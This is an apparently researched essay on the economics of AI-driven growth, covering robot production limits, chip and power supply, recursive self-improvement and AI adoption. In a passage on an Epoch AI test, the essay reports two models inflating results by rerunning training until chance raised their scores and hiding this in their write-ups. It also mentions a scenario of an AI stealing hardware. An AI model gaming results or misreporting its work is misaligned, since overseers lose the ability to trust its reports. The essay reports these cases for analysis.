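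Another proposal is to add digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. This changes less than it appears to. Machines in the model can already do an entire task alone, so a digital worker that can do only what other machines can do is one more machine. A digital worker that could also teach a kindergarten class would make a big difference, but then the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, and when. The same is true of self-improving AI, which, as Coey points out, the model doesn't separate from other kinds of progress. Even unlimited software adds only a few percent to output if it can't take over new tasks.

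Coey's last objection is the strongest, because it applies even if some tasks always need people. In the model, either a person or a machine does a task, and a better machine never makes a person better at it. In practice, an electrician might use AI to find a fault in minutes instead of hours. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a number they chose "via introspection". Over thirty years, that makes people 16 percent more productive. If AI raised the rate to 2 percent, they would be 81 percent more productive, and every remaining weak link would constrain output that much less. AI can't speed up every task, however, because some take a fixed amount of time, such as sitting with a confused patient through the night.

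The blogger who expects capable robots by about 2030 makes the simpler objection that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. On this view, automation was slow in the past because each machine could do only one kind of job. AI systems began to carry what they learned from one task to another about a decade ago, but the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect.

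The model supports the first part of this. When machines can do every task, output depends only on how many machines there are and how good they are, and the human bottleneck disappears. But an early date for robots is not enough to produce growth of 30 percent by 2040, as the blogger expects. Once everything is automated, growth is:

share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − wear and tear + improvement in machines

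Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, that a dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year, and that 5 percent of capital wears out annually. If those numbers still held in 2030 and machines everywhere improved by 10 percent a year, as in the computer industry, growth would start at 13 percent and reach 30 percent in the early 2040s, which is close to the blogger's forecast. If machines improved by about 4 percent a year, as they have in the economy as a whole, growth would start at 7 percent and not reach 30 percent until the 2060s. If owners invested half of output and machines improved at the faster rate, growth would start at 25 percent. The forecast therefore holds only if robots arrive early and either machines improve rapidly or owners invest a much larger share of output.

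The blogger expects weak links after 2030, such as energy. The model doesn't include energy as a separate input, so it can't be used to estimate how serious an energy constraint would be. The figures in the gas table would still apply to an economy that had automated all its labour if its power supply stopped growing.

### Work that growth can leave behind

The economy may also be able to grow without some of its weak links. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which has value but need not expand for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo assumes that AI can do any kind of valuable work given enough computing power. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

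Every task is a bottleneck in Jones and Tonetti's formula, but Restrepo also allows for tasks that are not. Live theatre might be an example, if audiences are happy to become a thousand times richer in other respects without seeing a thousand times as many plays. Caring and playing sports, which are on Jones and Tonetti's list of hard tasks, might not be bottlenecks either, although an electrician's work wiring new factories would be. This is similar to how an industry that only makes machines doesn't need waiters.

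In Restrepo's model, output eventually rises in direct proportion to computing power and labour added together, and people earn what it would cost to replace them with computers. Suppose a unit of computing power adds $5,000 a year to output and ten units can do one person's work. Each person then earns $50,000 a year. With 100 workers and 1,000 units, half of all income goes to labour. If computing power then grows to a million units, output becomes about 500 times larger and wages stay the same, but labour's share falls to 0.1 percent.

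Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) summarise the result in *Discussion*, their published response, as growth that no longer depends on human labour. Growth still depends on computing power, and the basic equation in Restrepo's slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, has no separate term for land, metals or electricity. The result also describes where the economy ends up, not how long it takes to get there. If machines can do nearly all the bottleneck work by 2035 but can't do the rest until 2075, the need for people to do the rest could limit growth for forty years, even though the economy would eventually manage without them.

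## How fast robots and factories can be multiplied

Robots that could rewire a building or run a kindergarten class would do little for growth until there were millions of them. To make that many, companies would have to build factories and get parts from other companies. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, considers how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as they could get.

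Two methods can be used to estimate how fast robots and factories can be multiplied. One takes the current growth rate of production and adjusts it by how much wars and other emergencies have sped up the production of other goods. The other starts from what a much bigger robot industry would need, using the time factories take to build and the number of robots that the world's present supply of each part would allow.

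### Production in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière give these estimates for five kinds of robot:

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |

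The humanoid trend is the most dramatic but the least reliable, because it began with a few hundred robots and most buyers so far have wanted them for research or marketing, not for useful work. If it continued until 2031, factories would be making about 75 million humanoids a year. Four-legged robots are a better guide because companies use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers now sell basic models for about $1,600, more than 90 percent below the prices of the American firm Boston Dynamics.

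Humanoid production has kept growing quickly since the report came out in April. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026), as many as in all of 2025 (Counterpoint Research, *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) projected more than 50,000 for the full year, which would mean a doubling time of about seven months.

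Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three figures for the first half of 2026: 19,100 worldwide, 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites a count of just over 13,000. The differences among the 2026 figures matter less for a 2030 forecast than they seem to, because the gap between 19,100 and 30,000 is less than five months' growth at the current pace.

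More than 60 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 still went into entertainment, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans." So production is growing fast even without the surge in demand that a capable robot would cause.

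Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies slower annual growth than in 2025.

### What wars did to production

To see what a surge in demand might do, Denain and Rivière compared the annual output growth of several products before and after one. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

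| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | After divided by before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | about 4.7 | 5 months |
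| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 | 30 months |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which excludes rubber and drones. Excluding rubber is reasonable, because the industry hardly existed before the war and took four years to build even with huge government funding. The drone figure of 32 percent growth a year looks too low. Denain and Rivière also report that wartime makers went from artisan workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, which must have required far faster growth. The 32 percent figure may include many drones that had nothing to do with the war.

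Output of four-legged robots doubles every 10 months, so it grows 2.3-fold in a year. A shock at the low end of the range would multiply this annual growth by 1.4, to 3.2-fold, and shorten the doubling time to about 7 months. A shock at the high end would raise growth to 5.1-fold a year and shorten the doubling time to about 5 months. Over three years, output would grow 12-fold with no shock, 33-fold with the smaller shock and almost 130-fold with the larger one.

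The same calculation produces a much more abrupt change for products that are growing slowly. The doubling time for robot arms would fall from eight years to between 10 and 20 months. Artillery shells went from no growth to a doubling time of 16 months, which suggests that such an abrupt change is not just a quirk of the method.

The wartime figures are a better guide to how fast a country can redirect its industry than to how fast industry as a whole can grow. Carmakers converted their plants to make military vehicles, so tank production soared partly because car production stopped. Robot makers could likewise take over factories and suppliers from the car industry as long as robots are a small part of manufacturing. A doubling time of five months for robots is therefore compatible with Binder's estimate that an automated industrial economy would take about a year to double.

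Denain and Rivière aren't sure whether these cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic as a guide to robot production. A government at war can order a company to make tanks, whereas a robot maker would have to outbid the company's other customers. But a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any of the products in the table, so robot makers could afford to bid very high.

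### Building the factories

Existing factories can raise their output only so far. To open a new one, a company has to put up a building, then install and test precision equipment, work out the production process and train the staff. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more.

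One likely reason for the difference is that Chinese factories are close to their suppliers. In *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Tao and Zhang (2026) quote the founder of a Shenzhen robot company as saying that it can find about 80 percent of its core components within 10 kilometres. A company that needs a part changed while setting up its production line can get a new version much sooner from a nearby supplier than from one on another continent. Slower permits in the West probably matter as well.

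Western companies can save time by converting factories they already have. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. But the Chinese figure matters more for world output, because Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

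This delay postpones growth but need not slow it afterwards, because companies can build many factories at once. To estimate how many, Denain and Rivière start with RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by the American company Agility. It makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, and Agility aims to reach 10,000. They assume it will make 6,000 a year, or about 0.09 per square foot. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet, or about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000.

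The estimate assumes that a factory will produce at least twelve times as much as it does today. However, car factories already make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, and assembling a humanoid is similar work.

A production line can also speed up a lot once it exists. The American robot maker Figure reports going from one humanoid a day to one an hour in less than 120 days. It had delivered just over 350 of that model, about two weeks' production at the higher rate, so it had yet to show that it could sustain that rate. Scaling up partly means redesigning the robot. Figure's *BotQ* explains that when the company timed every step in making its previous model, it found that the main causes of long assembly times were the number of parts and the slow way it machined them.

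### The gearboxes in the joints

Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a gearbox that trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, which have to be very precise. Denain and Rivière find that reducers would run out before any other part.

| Type of reducer | Typical place | Made per year | Used per humanoid | Humanoids this allows per year |
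|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | wrists and fingers | 12 million | about 12 | 1 million |

Surplus wrist gearboxes can't be used in thighs, so the scarcest type of gearbox limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025. If gearboxes became plentiful, the next limits would be certain sensors, at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and motors, at about 4.5 million. Most other parts are far from limiting production. For example, a million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1 percent of the cameras that factories already make.

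The cap is generous in assuming that humanoids get every strain wave reducer. Industrial robots use them too, so diverting them all would stop production of many of the robot arms that factories need. Better hands would also lower the cap. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple. However, warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and better software can partly compensate for simpler ones. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, for example, has done high-precision tasks with basic grippers.

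The shortage of reducers is also much easier to fix than a shortage of computer chips. Reducers need accuracy to within micrometres, not nanometres, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect production to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, and they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if there is a shock.

Recent news from suppliers points both ways. The Shanghai company EYOU sold 95,000 robot joints in 2025 and expects to sell more than a million in 2026, its brand director told Tao and Zhang. If each joint contains one reducer, a million would be enough for 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids. This is a company's own sales forecast, and it partly reflects one supplier's share of the market. The market as a whole is growing more slowly. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) cites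 an estimate that Chinese sales of strain wave reducers will rise from 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 to 4.8 billion in 2026. Growth of 26 percent a year doubles sales in three years, about the pace that Denain and Rivière expect without a shock. (If prices are falling, the number of reducers is growing faster than this.)

Rapid expansion can also hurt quality. EYOU's director said the company's concern is shifting from whether it can get parts to whether they are reliable. If 1 percent of joints fail in their first year, a robot with 30 joints has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure. Small error rates ruin many products in Kremer's O-ring theory for the same reason. A supplier that grows tenfold in a year has little time to find such faults before it has sold hundreds of thousands of joints.

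### A surge in demand at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combine all this in a scenario where robots become very useful at the end of 2027. They expect companies to be making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 four-legged robots a year by then. If production then grew at wartime rates, it would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their estimates based on factories and parts are lower, because companies would spend much of 2028 building and have only about two years of full-speed production.

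| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible if things go well | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

The first column's estimate is surprisingly cautious. If humanoid production had no shock and doubled every nine months from the end of 2027, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. In the cautious case, then, limits on factories and parts keep production at or below its earlier trend, however high demand is.

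The middle column may be too optimistic for humanoids and four-legged robots together, because both need planetary reducers. A four-legged robot uses about four and a humanoid six, so making 15 million four-legged robots and 10 million humanoids a year would take 120 million reducers. That is 40 times current world production, and Denain and Rivière's range goes up to only a 30-fold increase. The lower figures of 8 million four-legged robots and 5 million humanoids would take about 21 times current production, which is below that maximum.

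Ordinary market forecasts are much lower. The research firm IDC (2026) expects humanoid shipments to pass 510,000 by 2030. Much of this gap comes from the assumption that robots become able to do most manual work by the end of 2027, so the gap is weak evidence of how fast factories could respond if robots gained that ability.

Higher production should also make robots cheaper, which would help keep demand high. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the price of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumes that costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of production, as they did for solar energy. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million takes about ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to about $11,000. In some industries, though, costs have fallen by only 5 percent per doubling, and at that rate a humanoid would still cost about $60,000.

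Making ten million humanoids a year would be a large industry, but it would add little to the workforce, since billions of people do physical work. If production kept doubling every five to seven months, it would reach a billion a year three to four years later. By then, robot makers could no longer grow just by taking factories and parts from carmakers. Mines, steelworks and power stations would have to expand too.

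### Robots on the production line and AI in the office

Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, and they assume that ordinary human engineers and managers are in charge. Both choices favour the case for gradual change because they leave out things that could make all of this faster.

Robots building robots would probably make little difference at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need at most 120,000 workers, and those factories would build that many robots in less than five days. Assembly workers are therefore not the main shortage, and adding robots to the assembly lines wouldn't produce more gearboxes. Robots could help build factories and make parts once there were many of them, and Denain and Rivière expect this effect after the first few waves of production. It would matter much more later,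 when the whole industrial economy had to grow and human labour was scarce.

AI managers could help from the start by planning new factories, finding car-parts makers to convert, fixing problems on new production lines, and redesigning robots to use fewer of the scarce reducers. One commenter in the forum discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs* guesses that a superintelligent AI could raise production to a billion humanoids a year within about a year. The commenter cites the rocket company SpaceX, which seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, as evidence that good management can overcome bottlenecks.

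Going from 200,000 robots a year to a billion in one year would require production to double every month, about five times as fast as the high end of the wartime range. The SpaceX comparison is between a fast company and a slow one, while the wartime range already describes companies that were rushing, so the comparison doesn't support that speed even though its number seems right. A billion humanoids of the current design would also need about 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now. The commenter could reply that a superintelligence would invent a different design, and thinks it might even use nanotechnology. Production figures from human-run factories can't rule that out.

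Other assumptions in the report favour rapid growth. It assumes that the robots work, that money is unlimited, and that robot makers can outbid everyone else for parts. Its component table also counts finished reducers but not the machines that make them. To produce 30 times as many reducers, a company would need up to 30 times as much gear-cutting equipment, and would have to wait for the makers of that equipment to expand their own factories.

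## Whether AI development itself waits on the wider economy

A company that wants ten times as many robots has to wait for someone to make ten times as many gears, but to run ten times as many copies of an AI model it needs only more chips, or software that uses its existing chips ten times as efficiently. AI might therefore improve very quickly inside a few companies while the economy around them changes slowly.

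Researchers and AI models together look for better algorithms, which let a company train a more capable model on the same chips. That model then speeds up the search for the next improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the resulting acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with a fixed number of researchers and chips. If it wouldn't, AI progress depends on a growing supply of both, and therefore on the chipmakers, power companies and customers who provide or pay for them.

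### Improvement inside one project

The idea that such a loop might run inside a single project predates AI that can do research. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduced it through an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The reaction was that slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and without those the average was below one. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached an average of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

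Investment in AI also has fast and slow returns. Better software can speed up research within days, but a new chip factory takes years to build. Yudkowsky thought an AI might get enough from the fast returns alone, "without the need to build new chip factories first." As in the debate with Hanson, his argument relied on an AI being able to improve its own mind without its trading partners having to improve first.

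Yudkowsky contrasted this with two other possibilities. Returns might shrink so quickly that even millions of brilliant AIs would achieve little. Or a single AI might contribute so little compared with billions of people that most progress in AI would still come from the world economy, which would then speed up gradually. He attributed roughly the second view to Hanson.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI buying or stealing access to hundreds or thousands of times more hardware. That part of the fast scenario looks less plausible now than in 2013, because the largest projects no longer have that much room to grow. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world total passed 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch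 AI finds*. An AI that already had New Carlisle could therefore have multiplied its computing power only about twentyfold by taking every AI chip on Earth.

Software has more room to advance ahead of the wider economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that by 2026, training a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about one 700th of the original computing time. But researchers found those savings while their companies were hiring rapidly and buying many more chips, so we can't tell from this figure how fast software would improve without the extra staff and chips.

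### Where the chips come from

An AI chip passes through several industries, most of which have very few suppliers.

| Stage | What it involves | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Laying out the circuits | Nvidia, followed by Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei |
| Lithography machines | Printing the circuit pattern on silicon with light | ASML, the only seller of the most advanced type |
| Fabrication | Turning silicon wafers into working chips | TSMC for most leading AI chips, with Samsung and Intel as alternatives |
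| Memory | Making the fast memory that feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | Joining processor and memory into one unit | Mostly TSMC |

Google designs its own AI chips and so depends less on Nvidia, but it still needs the other four stages. ASML has suppliers of its own, including the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors in its machines. A shortage at any stage delays the finished product.

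Even so, the supply of chips has grown very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Meanwhile, the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The two trends can't both continue for long. If the largest training run today used 1 percent of a year's new computing power, then at these rates the largest run would use a full year's new computing power in less than seven years.

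### Power, neighbours and money

Chips also need electricity and buildings to house them. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. The New Carlisle data center alone has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and cost about $35 billion. Construction has not obviously slowed AI development so far. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, Epoch AI finds.

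Local opposition is becoming an obstacle to building data centres. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects because of it, and cancellations over three years add up to $85 billion, about two and a half times the cost of New Carlisle. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost almost every vote. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

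When a town votes against a project, chip suppliers can't get around the vote by working faster, and a more capable AI can't get around it by finding a better algorithm. But the vote stops the project only in that town, and the developer can move to another state or country with some delay. Such votes would limit AI's growth much more if whole states or the federal government also blocked projects.

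AI development also has to be paid for. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. AI developers' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that outside investors still cover most of their spending.

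Investors can fund AI research for years before revenue from customers covers it, provided they expect that revenue to come. Slow adoption in offices and hospitals could therefore slow research by persuading investors that the returns are too far off. World output also limits how long spending can keep growing rapidly. An industry that spent 1 percent of world output and tripled its spending every year would need all of that output in a little over four years, unless output grew much faster than it does now.

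Data is the remaining outside need, and people disagree about how serious it is. By one account, most of what looks like progress in algorithms is progress in data. A company can gain only once from filtering web text better. Practice tasks for training models are easier to produce in quantity, and AI can help write them. A record of how a particular hospital schedules its operations would be harder to produce with AI, because the hospital has to share it.

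### Can researchers stand in for computing power?

If the supply of chips stopped growing, millions of AI researchers might make up for it by choosing their experiments more carefully. Or they might all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how much computing power OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought per employee between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to wages, they bought far more per employee. This implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between computing power and researchers, which makes the two close substitutes.

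Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with a different measure. Larger models may need larger experiments, so they counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run. The elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all.

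The same behaviour can produce both results. In a hypothetical example, computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models come to require 100 times as much of it. A company responds by buying 100 times as much research computing per employee.

| What the company buys | Change in price relative to wages | Change in amount per employee | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
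| Computing power | 10 times cheaper | 100 times more | 2 |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | 10 times dearer | none | 0 |

In the first row, the company buys much more when the price falls. In the second, it keeps buying the same number of experiments even though each costs ten times as much, as if it had no alternative. Which row is right depends on whether a small experiment in 2024 was as useful as one of the same size in 2016.

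Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both use only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

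If the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is below one, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort no matter how many AI systems do research. Progress could then explode only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Other evidence suggests that chips matter a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a study in which algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements therefore help only companies with a lot of computing power. But companies that expected more chips every year had good reason to look for such improvements. With a fixed supply, they would look for others. AI might also get better than people at predicting how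 a large model will behave from tests on small ones, and companies would then get more out of each chip.

### How much research AI does

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined what coding agents do for the company's researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

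Doubling an AI agent's success rate can much more than double the time it saves. Suppose a researcher gives the agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and redoes the whole task if the agent failed. At a 23 percent success rate, this saves about 6 percent of the researcher's time, and at 46 percent it saves 29 percent.

That is still far from doing 46 percent of the research, because the figure covers only tasks that people chose to hand over. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents seldom did high-level planning in OpenAI's data up to August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that humans are "still central to AI development."

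*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models had to carry out a complete project, inventing a new technique for improving a trained language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their techniques with a method from a recent human paper that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The technique from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, or 15 percent after an adjustment for slowing down training. The technique from Anthropic's Fable 5 didn't improve performance.

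Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and they disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. A company that used such agents would have to check everything they claimed. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short of its results, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

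This is only one task, and a single human success is a demanding standard, since most human projects don't produce a method worth publishing. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast. The two sets of results are compatible. Agents do many parts of AI research, but they can't yet be trusted to choose the parts and put them together.

### How strong the loop is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates what it would take for the loop of AI improving AI research to sustain itself. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of algorithms has taken about a doubling of research effort and has added about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The loop therefore sustains itself if those extra points provide another doubling of research effort, or roughly 15 percent more per point.

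The best available estimate is that each point a model gains raises engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. It is based on Anthropic engineers' reports that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but the value of each point is rising.

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still amplify an improvement. If its strength is 0.56, a 1 percent improvement from new chips or new staff leads to a further 0.56 percent, then 0.31 percent, and so on, for a total of 2.3 percent. The table applies the same calculation to other productivity gains, assuming the strength stays constant.

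| Productivity gain from AI over the 16 points | Strength of the loop | Total improvement for each 1 percent from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 1.2 percent |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4 percent |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3 percent |
| 10 to 12 times | about 1 | no limit |

The first two rows use the range that technical workers gave in a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this calculation, Naam's estimate would fit a productivity gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times. So sceptics and optimists disagree largely because they believe different reports of productivity, and self-reports are poor evidence for either view.

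Experiments would be better, and METR has started to run them. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned models to participants and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If all AI research sped up that much, the loop would sustain itself as long as the two models were less than about four points apart. But this was a small pilot, and making a script faster is the kind of well-defined task that suits AI best.

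*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a less sceptical conclusion. In its model, the loop sustains itself only if two things improve quickly. AI has to take over more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to people become bottlenecks. It also has to do more work per chip, because taking on more tasks spreads the same chips more thinly. The first condition looks likely to hold. The second is almost exactly on the borderline, and the loop sustains itself in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. That share rises from zero when efficiency improves slowly to 85 percent when it improves fast. But the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and training, so 49 percent is too high if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right.

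### When abilities run ahead of their use

Even a self-sustaining loop might not change the economy much at first. The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats as separate from the broader abilities that customers pay for. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge.

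AI models' performance at real work already lags somewhat behind their measured capabilities. Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the best scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newly tested models met the organisation's standard for staff, although two of them topped its index of capabilities. Other businesses' use of AI lags further behind.

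A gap in abilities is not a problem for Hanson's view, since computers improved much faster than the economy for decades. It would be a problem if a company could turn its lead into wealth or power without selling much to anyone. OpenAI has moved a little toward UberTool, the imaginary firm that keeps its best tools to itself. The share of OpenAI's research computing used by its own coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. But the company still sells its models and needs investors who expect it to sell more.

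The weak-link forecasts allow for the gap between software and other tasks, because in them even unlimited software adds only a few percent to output while other tasks stay as they are. But if AI that excels at research designs a capable robot ten years sooner, physical work will also stop limiting output ten years sooner, and a forecast that assumes automation will continue at past rates will be too low.

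Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gap of this kind, since faster invention doesn't by itself make organisations change faster. A long gap would support their view, and would also make the sudden jump that Aschenbrenner predicted more likely, though later than he expected.

The view that industry will supply itself gains the most support if AI's abilities run far ahead of the rest of the economy. Binder's calculations start when machines can do every necessary job, and such an advanced AI could have the factory designs ready by then. But if AI research needs ever more chips, AI can't get that far ahead. The research would have to wait for chip plants and power stations that people are still building at the usual speed, and the automated factories would have to wait for the research.

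## How far AI has spread through the economy since 2022

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so economists now have four years of data on how the economy responds to this kind of AI. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown fifty-fold since the start of 2024, and a quarter of American businesses use AI, but the share of companies that report any effect on their profits is the same as a year ago. These figures are compatible because whether a firm uses AI, how much its employees use it, what the firm pays for it and how much it adds to output can change at different speeds.

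### Firms that use AI at all

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they use AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article on data compiled by the bank Goldman Sachs, reports that 25.0 percent did in the latest figures and 28.2 percent expected to within six months. The share is above 60 percent in computing and publishing. It is lower in industries that involve physical work, such as farming, transport and construction, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

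Long-run charts of this survey are misleading because its question changed in November 2025. Until then, the question covered AI used in "producing goods or services", so a bakery that used a chatbot only to write its adverts could reasonably have answered no. It now covers any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so part of any jump around that date comes from the new wording.

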